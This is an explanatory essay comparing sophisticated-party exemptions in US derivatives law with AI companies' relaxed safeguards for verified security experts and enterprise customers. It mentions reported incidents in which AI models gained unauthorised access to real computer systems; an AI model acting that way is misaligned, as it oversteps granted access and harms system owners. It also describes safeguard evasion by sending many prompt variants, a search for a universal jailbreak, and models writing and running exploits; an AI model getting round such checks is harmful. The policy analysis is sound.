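# Exemptions for sophisticated parties in derivatives law, and what they show about exempting enterprise and expert AI users from safety requirements

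## Derivatives, AI safeguards and the question of exempting experts

A sophisticated-party exemption frees people and firms from legal or safety requirements if the rule-maker judges them able to protect themselves. In December 2000, the US Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act (the 2000 Act), which exempted most privately traded derivatives between large or wealthy parties from oversight. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as an interest rate, a bond or a commodity. In 2010, after a financial crisis, Congress brought most of that market back under regulation.

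AI companies now make exemptions that look similar. They restrict what the public can do with their most capable models, then relax some of the restrictions for customers they have checked. Some lawmakers also set looser requirements when the user is a licensed professional. In both fields, the reasoning is roughly that professionals understand the risks and that a rule designed for the general public mostly hinders them. It is less clear how far the similarity goes. People who write about derivatives and those who write about access to AI have mostly worked separately, so much of the comparison has to be inference. It has to start with how a derivative works and what an AI safeguard does.

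### An interest-rate swap in numbers

A swap is a derivative in which two parties exchange payments calculated on an agreed sum, called the notional amount. Avdjiev, McGuire and von Peter (2025), in *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics*, give the example of a company that borrows $10 million at a floating rate, which moves with the market, and fears that the rate will jump. The company signs a swap with a bank, agreeing to pay a fixed rate on $10 million in exchange for receiving the floating rate on the same amount.

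To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose the loan and the swap both run for five years, interest falls due once a year, and the fixed rate is 4%. The company's position in any one year then depends on where the floating rate stands:

| Floating rate | Interest on the loan | Net payment under the swap | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200,000 | company pays $200,000 | $400,000 |
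| 4% | $400,000 | none | $400,000 |
| 6% | $600,000 | company receives $200,000 | $400,000 |

The company pays $400,000 whatever happens to interest rates, so it has in effect turned a floating-rate loan into a fixed-rate one. A speculator could sign the same swap without having a loan, and would gain or lose the amounts in the third column.

Nobody hands over the $10 million under the swap. The parties only multiply by it. For that reason the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), warned that the notional amount measures neither the value of a swap nor its riskiness. (The group consisted of the Treasury secretary and the heads of three federal financial agencies, and its report prepared the ground for the 2000 Act.)

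The company stands to lose the cost of replacing the contract. Suppose the bank fails after the first year's payment, when market rates have risen to 6%. Any other bank will now ask for a fixed rate of 6%. The extra two percentage points on $10 million come to $200,000 a year for the remaining four years, or about $693,000 in present value, discounted at 6%. That is the swap's market value to the company, about 7% of the notional amount. It was zero on the day of signing.

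The same gap exists across the whole market. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), from the derivatives industry's trade association, put the notional amount of all privately traded derivatives at $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025, more than ten times the figure the Working Group had. Their market value was $22.8 trillion, or 2.7% of the notional amount. After offsetting what each pair of parties owed each other, $3.4 trillion remained, or 0.4%. The notional amount therefore badly overstates the sum at risk. But the $3.4 trillion figure can also mislead, because it measures exposure at only one moment. The company's exposure to its bank went from nothing to $693,000 after one move in rates, and a shock large enough to bring down a bank will probably move many other prices too.

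In a credit default swap (CDS), the buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a named borrower defaults. A seller who covers $10 million of bonds for an annual fee of 1% collects $100,000 a year and owes $10 million if the borrower defaults and the bonds turn out to be worthless. Here the notional amount is the potential payout, as Avdjiev and colleagues point out, so it does measure something the seller could lose. The buyer need not own the bonds. Speculators who owned no Greek bonds used CDS to bet on a Greek default, until the European Union banned the practice for government debt in 2012. CDS are a small part of the market by notional amount, at $11.0 trillion at the end of 2025 according to ISDA.

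### Counterparties, margin and clearing

The company in the example faces the risk that its counterparty, the party on the other side of the contract, will no longer be in business in year four. The size of that risk depends on where the company trades.

Derivatives traded on an exchange have standard terms, and members of the public can trade them through a broker. In over-the-counter (OTC) trading, the two parties deal directly and can negotiate the terms, which suits a company that needs a swap to match the dates and amounts of a particular loan. In 1999 the President's Working Group described OTC trading as almost entirely a business between institutions.

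Exchanges protect traders from each other through margin and clearing. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003), a background report for Congress, illustrates both with a corn futures contract. A trader agrees to buy 5,000 bushels later at $2.20 each, or $11,000 in total, and deposits about $500 as margin, which is collateral against what the trader may come to owe. Traders settle gains and losses every day, so a fall of ten cents a bushel costs the trader $500, the whole deposit, which must be paid immediately so that the debt cannot grow. In clearing, a central body called the clearing house places itself between buyer and seller and bears the loss if either defaults, so a futures trader does not need to know who is on the other side. Jickling notes that swap traders had to judge and bear the risk of default themselves under the exemption that regulators had given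 swaps before 2000.

OTC traders can use margin and clearing too. If the bank in the example had posted collateral as rates rose, the company would have been holding about $693,000 when the bank failed. But the parties have to agree to post collateral, or the law has to require it, and collateral ties up money that both would rather use elsewhere. Reforms since the 2008 crisis have pushed much of the market into clearing. ISDA estimates that clearing houses now clear at least 64.9% of interest-rate derivatives and 54.0% of CDS by notional amount.

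### What restricts the use of a frontier model

Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

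Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use. The most basic is training the model itself to refuse certain requests. Because users find ways to get around these refusals, developers add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. A weaker model answered those requests instead.

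Anthropic tuned these classifiers to be cautious and said openly that they would catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affected some users far more than others. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so a cancer researcher would have met the restriction constantly and a novelist perhaps never. Much of this work is dual-use. A defender and an attacker can ask about a software flaw in exactly the same words, which gives a classifier that works on the text little basis for telling them apart. Most of the case for exempting experts is that the identity of the person asking might distinguish the two when the text can't.

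Another safeguard is monitoring use over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. The attack is visible only as a pattern across prompts, so the company has to keep the prompts to detect it. Anthropic therefore stores prompts and outputs for its most capable models for 30 days. Many business customers had previously bought zero data retention, under which the AI company keeps neither. If the company finds misuse through monitoring, it can ban the account.

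Developers, the companies that build the models, have duties under state statutes. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Congress has enacted no comprehensive equivalent, although Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states would accept compliance with substantially equivalent federal standards for some of their duties. The state laws require disclosure more than any particular level of safety, and Moses points out that nothing sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes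 the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

Deployers, the businesses and professionals who use a model with their own customers, patients or staff, can also have duties. Once the relevant part of the European Union's AI Act applies, for example, deployers of systems it classes as high-risk will have to follow the supplier's instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight. Deployers are already subject to ordinary law on negligence and professional conduct.

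### Three groups of users

Large business customers, verified technical experts and licensed professionals all have some claim to lighter treatment, and they want different things.

Large businesses object mostly to data retention, because a bank or law firm holds information that it may not be allowed to leave on a supplier's computers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports talks with more than 100 such customers, including the security chiefs of the largest US banks, about keeping the monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. These storage options don't change the model's behaviour, so the biology classifier still applies to a bank that uses them.

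Technical experts want to be exempt from the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities in their own field through verification programmes. In June Anthropic applied the 30-day retention rule to Mythos as well as Fable.

Whether a user is a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, matters mainly in legislation. A law may set lighter requirements for an AI tool or its maker when such a professional stands between the tool and the patient or client.

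One hospital could belong to all three groups, but there is no reason to expect most users to. A bank may qualify by size even if the employee using the AI has no security training. A two-person firm that tests networks for weaknesses may be far more skilled than that employee but have no money to pay for an accident. A family doctor answers to a medical board but may know very little about how language models fail. Size is at most evidence of the ability to pay for damage, not of skill. Derivatives law has relied mostly on legal type and wealth.

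### Public law and company rules

The comparison is awkward because the 2000 Act lifted public law, while most of the limits on AI users come from the company that sells the model. Congress exempted most OTC derivatives between sophisticated parties from a statute, and it took another statute to bring them back under regulation. Under state law, Anthropic can decide whether to run a biology classifier or store prompts for 30 days. A customer who gets a waiver is therefore excused from a supplier's terms but is still subject to the criminal law on hacking.

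Company rules can also change quickly. Anthropic imposed 30-day retention in June 2026. In September it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable while it built a substitute, and in November enterprise customers could start keeping prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). In between, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had assured customers that its own zero-retention offer would continue. Anthropic attributes its change to regulated customers who found retention difficult, and it would be too strong to say that OpenAI's assurance forced it. Still, a company that writes its own safety terms does so while competing for customers who want those terms loosened.

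But the seller has its own reasons to be careful about whom it exempts, because an attack that used its model could damage its reputation and lead to lawsuits and stricter laws. It can also tighten a rule within days, which no legislature can do. Government can be involved in these private decisions too. Anthropic said in June that it would widen access to Mythos in consultation with the US government.

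### Who bears the harm

If the bank fails, the company with the $10 million loan loses $693,000, however well its treasurer understands swaps. If the company then can't pay its suppliers, they lose money because of a contract they had never heard of. Economists call the suppliers' loss an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who did not agree to the transaction.

A security firm that uses a model with its cyber safeguards lifted may have excellent staff, but anyone who steals the firm's login gets its permissions without its staff's judgement. Anthropic lists stolen business credentials among the misuse it has seen. The model can also go wrong by itself. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The owners of a system that such a model breaks into have passed no test of sophistication, and nobody asked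 them to accept the risk. An exemption based on the user's competence leaves open who bears the harm when the user or the tool fails.

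## How derivatives law came to exempt sophisticated parties

### The exchange rule and the trouble with swaps

Federal regulation of futures began in 1922 with a law on grain trading that became the Commodity Exchange Act. Its central rule was that futures contracts, such as the corn contract described earlier, had to trade on an approved exchange. Legislators expected exchanges to restrain speculation and encourage hedging, which means using a derivative to reduce a risk one already has. In 1974 Congress extended the rule well beyond farm products and put a new agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), in charge. Oil and other goods were scarce at the time. Jickling explains that Congress wanted to protect investors and also feared that speculation and manipulation in futures would distort the prices of the goods themselves. The rule was therefore partly meant to protect people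 who did not trade futures.

The same 1974 law exempted professionals' private trading in foreign currency and government securities. The Treasury had asked Congress for this exemption, arguing that small investors took no part in such trading and that it worked well with little oversight.

When swaps appeared in the 1980s, it was unclear whether they were legally futures, because the two do much the same economic job. The CFTC left swaps alone, and it did not supervise the banks and securities firms that were the main dealers. But if a court had decided that a swap was a future, the swap would have been illegal, because it had not been traded on an exchange. This gave the losing side of a swap a reason to go to court. If the floating rate drops to 2%, for example, the company with the $10 million loan owes its bank $200,000 a year, and could try to escape the debt by arguing that the contract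 was void. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* describes the fear that one such ruling might have voided trillions of dollars in contracts.

In July 1989 the CFTC tried to calm the market with a policy statement, later reprinted in the Federal Register (2000). It said that most swaps had features of futures but that futures regulation did not suit them. It promised not to regulate a swap if the parties had tailored its terms individually, neither could end it early without the other's consent, and no clearing house or routine margin system backed it. Both parties also had to be trading in connection with their line of business, and nobody could market the swap to the public. The average swap then had a notional amount of about $24 million, which already kept most of the public out.

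The promise offered less protection than it seemed to, because in 1989 the CFTC had no power to exempt a futures contract from the exchange rule. If a court found that a swap was a future, the rule would apply despite the CFTC's statement. In 1992 Congress gave the CFTC the power to grant exemptions that were in the public interest, provided that only "appropriate persons" traded under them. The CFTC could grant these exemptions without deciding whether swaps were futures.

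### The four conditions of 1993

The CFTC used this power in January 1993. Its exemption covered a swap that met four conditions:

- Both parties were "eligible swap participants", a list of institutions, governments, businesses and rich individuals.
- The swap did not belong to a class of interchangeable contracts with standard economic terms.
- Each party's creditworthiness was a material consideration in the deal.
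- The parties did not trade on a facility where many participants could accept one another's offers.

Only the first condition concerns who the parties are. The CFTC added the others partly to stop an unregulated exchange from developing under the name of a swap market. It also kept its powers to act against fraud and manipulation. The 1993 rule was therefore a conditional exemption, which lifts some requirements and keeps or adds others.

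The requirement that creditworthiness matter had the unfortunate side effect of forbidding clearing, because a clearing house makes the other party's credit irrelevant. This ruled out one of the main protections that exchange traders had. The trade association ISDA later complained of a "Hobson's Choice" between legal certainty and clearing. Traders were also moving away from the other conditions. By 2000, according to Jickling, the market for financial swaps met only the first of the four.

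### Born's questions and the freeze

Brooksley Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996. In May 1998 the agency published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a concept release, which asks for comments before anyone drafts a rule. It gave these reasons for reopening the subject. The notional amount of the main interest-rate and currency contracts had risen by 154% in two and a half years. New users with varying degrees of sophistication had entered the market. Losses had become larger and more frequent, even among big firms that said they were hedging, and some had reached pension funds and school districts.

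The agency then asked dozens of questions, including whether traders could use swaps to manipulate commodity prices, whether the swap market set prices that other people relied on, and whether some eligible participants needed more protection. It also asked about clearing, capital, sales practices, record-keeping and reporting. It said it had no preconceived result and was as open to loosening the exemption as to tightening it, and that any added restrictions would apply only to new contracts.

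The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected publicly on the day the CFTC approved the release. Their objection had a legal basis. Under an agreement that Congress had written into law in the 1980s, futures on a single company's shares or bonds were illegal even on an exchange, and the CFTC had no power to waive that ban. Any official hint that swaps might be futures therefore cast doubt on the legality of equity swaps and credit default swaps, and the CFTC could not remove that doubt by granting an exemption. Earlier that year, it had alarmed dealers in those contracts with a letter to the SEC. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets later cited both episodes as reasons to change the law. Still, the CFTC said plainly in the release that it was not changing the status of any existing contract,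 and an agency can hardly supervise an exemption without being free to ask whether it still works.

The Treasury proposed a law to stop the CFTC from acting, and a similar bill was before the House. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Born (1998) told a House committee on 24 July that the House bill would prevent the agency from acting even in a market emergency. Six days later she gave a Senate committee a similar warning about the Treasury's draft. Meanwhile the CFTC extended the deadline for comments twice, to 13 October. On that day a committee of the Securities Industry Association, the main trade body for securities firms, sent its reply, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), which opened by disagreeing with the agency.

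Congress enacted the freeze later in October. It limited the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until 30 March 1999 and fixed the legal status of swaps that relied on the existing exemptions. Born left the agency in 1999, before the Working Group reported.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Between Born's testimony and the freeze, events at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bore on the questions in the release. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for rich people and institutions. Two of LTCM's partners had won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for work on pricing derivatives. The fund bet mainly that gaps between the prices of similar securities would narrow, and because each gap was tiny, it borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile. In August 1998 it held about $125 billion in assets, plus derivatives with a notional amount of around $1.4 trillion.

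Russia defaulted on part of its debt that month. Investors rushed into the safest securities, the gaps widened, and LTCM lost most of its capital. If LTCM had defaulted, its counterparties would all have tried to replace their contracts and sell their collateral at once, in markets that were already falling. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main creditors together, and in late September 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion to keep the fund going.

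Few parties are more sophisticated than LTCM and its banks. The banks had wanted its business so much that many asked for no initial margin, which an exchange would have required. In defense of private dealing, the creditors paid for the rescue themselves and no taxpayer lost money. But a central bank had to bring the creditors together, and it did so because of the danger to firms and markets that had made no contract with LTCM.

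### The argument from consent

The first argument for exempting sophisticated parties is that they consent to the deal. Suppose the company in the example wants a swap whose dates match its loan, and a bank will sell it one but no exchange will. Both the company and the bank employ people who understand the contract, both can pay for legal advice, and either can walk away. A party worried about default can demand collateral or a better price even when the law doesn't require margin. A regulator who blocks the deal or makes it more expensive overrides two parties who know their own business better than the regulator does, and leaves both worse off in their own judgment.

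When two professionals make a derivatives deal, the loser pays, so each has a strong reason to check the other. The whole loss falls on a party that accepted the risk in return for something it wanted, which leaves neither with grounds for complaint. A retail customer might have grounds, having had little information and no power to negotiate, and the law has good reason to treat that customer differently. Respecting the professionals' choice also requires courts to enforce it. Legal uncertainty gave every losing party a possible way out of a bargain it had freely made, at the expense of the party that had kept its side.

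This argument is strong, and sufficient for many purposes, such as opposing rules that require a dealer to judge whether a swap suits its customer. But people can waive only protections that exist for their own benefit. A miller who is happy to trade wheat futures off an exchange cannot waive bread buyers' interest in an honest wheat price. The argument also assumes that whoever loses on the trade can cover the loss and still pay its suppliers.

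Consent is no reason to lift rules against fraud, either. Someone who agrees to a swap because the other side lied about it has not accepted the real risk. If anything, honest information matters more when the parties rely on their own judgement than when an official checks the terms.

### The Working Group's four premises

In November 1999 the President's Working Group, which now included Born's successor William Rainer, recommended that Congress exclude most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. Its members found no compelling evidence of problems that would justify regulating such swaps under the Act, and they gave four reasons for exclusion. The first, a short version of the argument from consent, was that sophisticated counterparties "simply do not require the same protections" as retail investors. The others were that most dealers already had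 a federal supervisor, that most of the contracts were hard to manipulate, and that their prices did not significantly guide other markets. Because the parties' consent does not cover the interests of outsiders, the case that exclusion was acceptable for outsiders rested mainly on these last three reasons.

The first premise was weaker than the group suggested. The CFTC's release had cited a count of 360 substantial losses by derivatives users, compiled by the General Accounting Office, which audits government for Congress, although some involved contracts outside the CFTC's remit. Procter & Gamble, which had a large treasury department, took a $157 million charge in 1994 after rates moved against complicated swaps it had bought from Bankers Trust, and it accused the bank of deceiving it. Disputes like this one suggest that a large, generally competent firm can still misjudge a particular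 product, although a loss alone doesn't prove that the firm misunderstood the risk, since hedges and informed bets can lose money too.

School districts pose a different problem, because an official consents on behalf of taxpayers. The Working Group believed that if such bodies should not trade certain derivatives, the laws governing them should prohibit it. That is reasonable where such laws exist and work.

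The group had good evidence on the supervision of dealers, since the world's 25 largest derivatives dealers in 1998 were all banks, securities firms or their affiliates. But its own report described how securities and futures firms often dealt in swaps through affiliates that were generally unregulated. After LTCM, the group had concluded that the Treasury, the SEC and the CFTC could not get enough information about these affiliates, and it asked Congress to give the agencies more access. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, declined to endorse even this, though he deferred to the agencies responsible. A few other dealers belonged to insurance, finance and energy companies, and the group recommended only monitoring them because their market share was small, though the insurer AIG later showed that market share in 1998 was a poor guide to the danger.

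To limit systemic risk, the risk that one failure disables many firms, the group relied mainly on what it called "private counterparty discipline". It expected dealers to limit their lending to and trading with risky partners, although LTCM's banks had failed to do so 14 months earlier. The group argued that dealers had generally managed such risks well. That may have been true on most days, but systemic risk depends on what happens on the exceptional ones.

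The third premise, that the contracts were hard to manipulate, was sound for the case the group had in mind. Most swaps settle in cash against a price from another, much larger market, and a trader can't push up interest rates across the economy by signing interest-rate swaps. But the group missed that traders could manipulate a benchmark without moving the underlying market. Many swaps settled on Libor, a benchmark based on a panel of banks' estimates of the rates at which they could borrow. In the following decade, traders at Barclays and other banks got colleagues to adjust those estimates so that the traders' own derivatives would pay more.

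The group treated the fourth premise as a fact about 1999 that might change. It said that if people came to use prices on electronic swap markets widely as the basis for other deals, limited regulation might become necessary, and the CFTC might be the right regulator. The group deserves credit for recommending that a young market be left alone while also naming the development that should prompt a second look. But an agency needs data to know whether prices in a private market have begun to guide prices elsewhere, or whether problems have become compelling, and under a complete exclusion traders have no general duty to report that data.

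The group also deserves credit for its proposals on clearing. It saw that the old conditions kept swaps out of clearing houses and proposed to remove that obstacle. Because a clearing house concentrates the risks of a whole market, the group insisted that any clearing house for swaps have a regulator. It is therefore unfair to accuse these officials of ignoring systemic risk. But they made clearing available and did not require it, and each pair of traders would weigh the cost of clearing against their own risk without counting the risk to everyone else.

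### What the CFTC did in December 2000

While Congress worked on the problem, the CFTC published a revised exemption in the Federal Register on 13 December 2000. It dropped the requirements that swaps be non-standard and that creditworthiness be a consideration, and it allowed clearing through an authorised clearing house. It also stopped a losing party from escaping a contract merely because the deal had missed a condition of the exemption. The CFTC kept its rules against fraud and manipulation for transactions otherwise subject to them.

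By the end of 2000, a conditional CFTC exemption had solved much of the problem that Congress was about to solve with a blanket one. Equity and credit swaps still needed a statute because the CFTC could not waive the ban on single-stock futures. A later commission could also revoke the exemption, and after 1998 the industry had little wish to depend on the CFTC's goodwill. People can disagree about the second reason, because the power to reconsider an exemption creates uncertainty for dealers but is also a safeguard for anyone worried about how the market might change.

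### What the 2000 Act removed and kept

President Clinton signed the 2000 Act on 21 December. The law kept the general ban on trading futures outside regulated markets, as Mitchell points out in *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, but made very large exceptions to it. The final text, U.S. Congress' *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000), had reached the House as a new bill only a week before, but earlier versions had circulated for months.

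Three sections of the amended Commodity Exchange Act did most of the work. All of them apply to "eligible contract participants", the law's new name for sophisticated parties, which it defines mostly by legal type and size of assets. They differ in the contracts they cover:

- Section 2(d) covers "excluded commodities", a term that takes in interest rates, currencies, securities and credit risk.
- Section 2(g) covers swaps on anything except farm products, as long as the parties negotiate them individually and don't use a trading facility, meaning a market where many participants can deal with one another.
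- Section 2(h) covers "exempt commodities", which are whatever is neither financial nor agricultural. In practice that means mainly energy and metals.

The table shows which Commodity Exchange Act duties each section left in place, based on the text of the U.S. Code's *Jurisdiction of Commission; liability of principal for act of agent* (2000).

| Duty | Financial derivatives traded privately, 2(d)(1) | Individually negotiated swaps, 2(g) | Energy and metals traded privately, 2(h)(1) | Energy and metals on electronic markets, 2(h)(3) |
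|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange trading | None | None | None | None |
| Clearing | Optional, with oversight of the clearing house | Optional, with oversight of the clearing house | Optional, with oversight of the clearing house | Optional, with oversight of the clearing house |
| Margin | None | None | None | None |
| Capital | None | None | None | None |
| Reporting | None | None | None | Market operator notifies the CFTC, gives it access or reports, and keeps records for five years |
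| Fraud rules | None | None | Apply unless both parties are commercial entities | Apply |
| Manipulation rules | None | None | Apply | Apply |

A "commercial entity" is a narrower class of eligible participant, such as a firm that can deliver the commodity or regularly deals in it. Section 2(d) also let certain participants trade financial derivatives on electronic markets for their own accounts, again without fraud or manipulation rules. "None" means none under this statute, since bank supervisors still set capital requirements for banks and any two parties could agree on margin.

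Most of the entries for exchange trading, margin, capital and reporting were not new, because the 1993 exemption had already freed qualifying swaps from those duties. The larger change, shown in the last two rows, was that Congress removed the fraud and manipulation rules for financial derivatives and negotiated swaps. The CFTC had kept those rules both in 1993 and in its revision eight days earlier.

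Congress also limited the SEC, which might otherwise have claimed authority over swaps based on shares or bonds. The U.S. Code's *Swap agreements* section barred the agency from registering these contracts, or even suggesting that anyone register them. A parallel section barred it from requiring reports or records as a precaution against fraud, manipulation or insider trading. The SEC could still bring a case after a fraud, but it could not make traders keep the records that might have revealed one. The Working Group, by contrast, had wanted the SEC to have more information about securities firms' swap affiliates.

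The Act also overrode state gambling laws for exempt derivatives. A speculator's interest-rate swap is a bet, and some state laws made bets unenforceable or banned "bucket shops", businesses that took wagers on market prices without buying or selling anything. The Act left general state rules against fraud in place, so a cheated party could still sue under them. The Working Group had recommended the override, which follows from the argument from consent, because if the parties may make the bargain, a court should enforce it.

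### Energy and the Enron loophole

Congress departed furthest from the Working Group's advice in its treatment of energy. The group had unanimously recommended that the exclusion not cover commodities with a finite supply. It cited several well-known attempts to corner metals markets and noted that cash markets for many goods depend on futures prices. The group would have let the CFTC keep its power to grant exemptions case by case, which the agency had used in April 1993 to exempt private energy contracts between companies in the business.

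Sections 2(g) and 2(h) instead exempted energy and metals by statute. Critics named the result the "Enron loophole", after the energy trading company that had lobbied for it. They usually mean section 2(h), especially its provision for electronic markets. On paper, though, section 2(g) was more generous. Section 2(h) kept the ban on manipulation, but an individually negotiated gas swap could qualify under section 2(g), where the Act applied no such ban.

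When first introduced in the House, U.S. Congress' *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* already had a section on exempt commodities, listed in its table of contents. This complicates the popular story that somebody slipped the energy exemption into the bill at the last moment.

It is also hard to blame the Act for the California electricity crisis, the event people most often connect with it. Wholesale power prices had been soaring since the summer of 2000, months before the Act became law. Enron's best-known schemes there exploited the rules of the state's physical power market, which a different federal regulator oversaw. Its trading website, EnronOnline, had opened in 1999 under the CFTC's earlier exemptions, so the Act mostly confirmed freedom that Enron already had. Enron was the buyer or seller in every trade on the site, so for most of its life the site was not a market among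 many participants and did not need the Act's provision for electronic markets.

The evidence from the gas market is better. In 2003 the CFTC accused Enron and one of its traders of using EnronOnline to manipulate the price of gas on a day in July 2001 at Henry Hub, the Louisiana delivery point that sets the benchmark for American gas. Enron, already bankrupt, settled the next year. The CFTC could bring the case because Congress had kept the ban on manipulation for these trades. The alleged conduct was also the kind the Working Group had warned about, in which a trader moves the price of a physical commodity in limited supply. It is impossible to know whether earlier reporting would have exposed it sooner, but the CFTC brought the case almost two years after the event.

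A clearer test came in 2006, when the hedge fund Amaranth held very large natural gas positions on the New York Mercantile Exchange, a regulated market that could limit traders' positions. In August the exchange told Amaranth to cut back. Amaranth reduced its holdings there and increased them on the Intercontinental Exchange, an electronic market that was exempt under section 2(h)(3) and had no such limits. The two markets' contracts were nearly identical, and the exempt ones settled at the regulated exchange's price. In September gas prices fell, and Amaranth lost about $6 billion.

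Amaranth's investors had consented to that risk, but the utilities that had bought winter gas during the summer had not. A Senate subcommittee concluded in 2007 that Amaranth's trading had raised the prices they paid, and some passed the cost on to households. How much of the rise Amaranth caused is debatable, because weather and storage levels also affect gas prices. The failure of the position limits is clearer. The exchange could limit a large trader only if the trader could not trade elsewhere, and the exemption had given traders another place to trade.

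In 2008 Congress gave the CFTC power to impose position limits and reporting requirements on contracts in these exempt electronic markets if the contracts played a significant part in setting prices. The Working Group had proposed a similar test nine years earlier for deciding when a swap market needed a regulator.

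## What AI companies relax for verified experts and business customers

OpenAI and Anthropic created most of their exemptions during 2026 and have revised them every few months since. Their expert programmes change what a model will do for a verified user, and their data terms for large businesses change how much of a customer's use the AI company can see. Google also restricts its most cyber-capable configuration to a separate tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

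### OpenAI's access for security work

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also obstructed honest security work, so the company would refuse fewer requests from users who verified their identity. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's main model trained to refuse fewer security requests.

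Two examples in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) show how the access levels differ. A user first asks for code that exploits a publicly known software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to help detect the flaw instead. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit, which a defender can use to check that a patch works. The user then asks the model to test the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber breaks into the target, a test service. Nothing in the request shows who owns the target, so preventing misuse depends heavily on how well OpenAI chooses its users.

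In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to the general model, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5% of these with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, answered 95.0%.

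The tiny gain under Blue shows that the model's trained refusals, which Blue leaves in place, were blocking nearly all of these requests. The two tiers therefore relax different things, since Blue lifts a filter around the model and Red supplies a different model. OpenAI chose requests from the dangerous end of security work, so Blue may still be useful for everyday defence.

The Red models now give experts stronger capabilities as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to also be better at finding unknown flaws and writing exploits, although GPT-5.6 Sol still beat it on some tests. A successor followed in November, and according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, it is trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

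The same approval unlocks less on newer general models. Under OpenAI's current published terms for Daybreak, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue approval gets the same GPT-6.2 Astra as someone with no approval. OpenAI has a reason for caution, because GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that such a model, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

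OpenAI also adds requirements that ordinary users don't face. It verifies identity, monitors use and requires legal attestations, and from September it required hardware security keys for individual accounts. Reduced refusals stay off until an approved user turns them on. Approved users may not pass their access on to customers, but partners are an exception. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies including Accenture, IBM and Cisco may build the models into security products and client services. These partners then have to handle some of the controls that OpenAI handles elsewhere.

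### Anthropic's Fable, Mythos and the three cyber tiers

Anthropic relaxes safeguards one subject at a time. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a small group of security teams and companies that maintain critical software. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June, it gave those members Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted.

When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks, the classifiers stopped it from making any progress, yet Anthropic described Mythos 5, the same model, as having the strongest cyber capabilities in the world. The Fable 5 tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers. In separate trials, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would defeat the safeguards across the board, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress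 towards one in a short session.

In October Anthropic reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers, which cover Mythos and recent versions of its Opus and Sonnet models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
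|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
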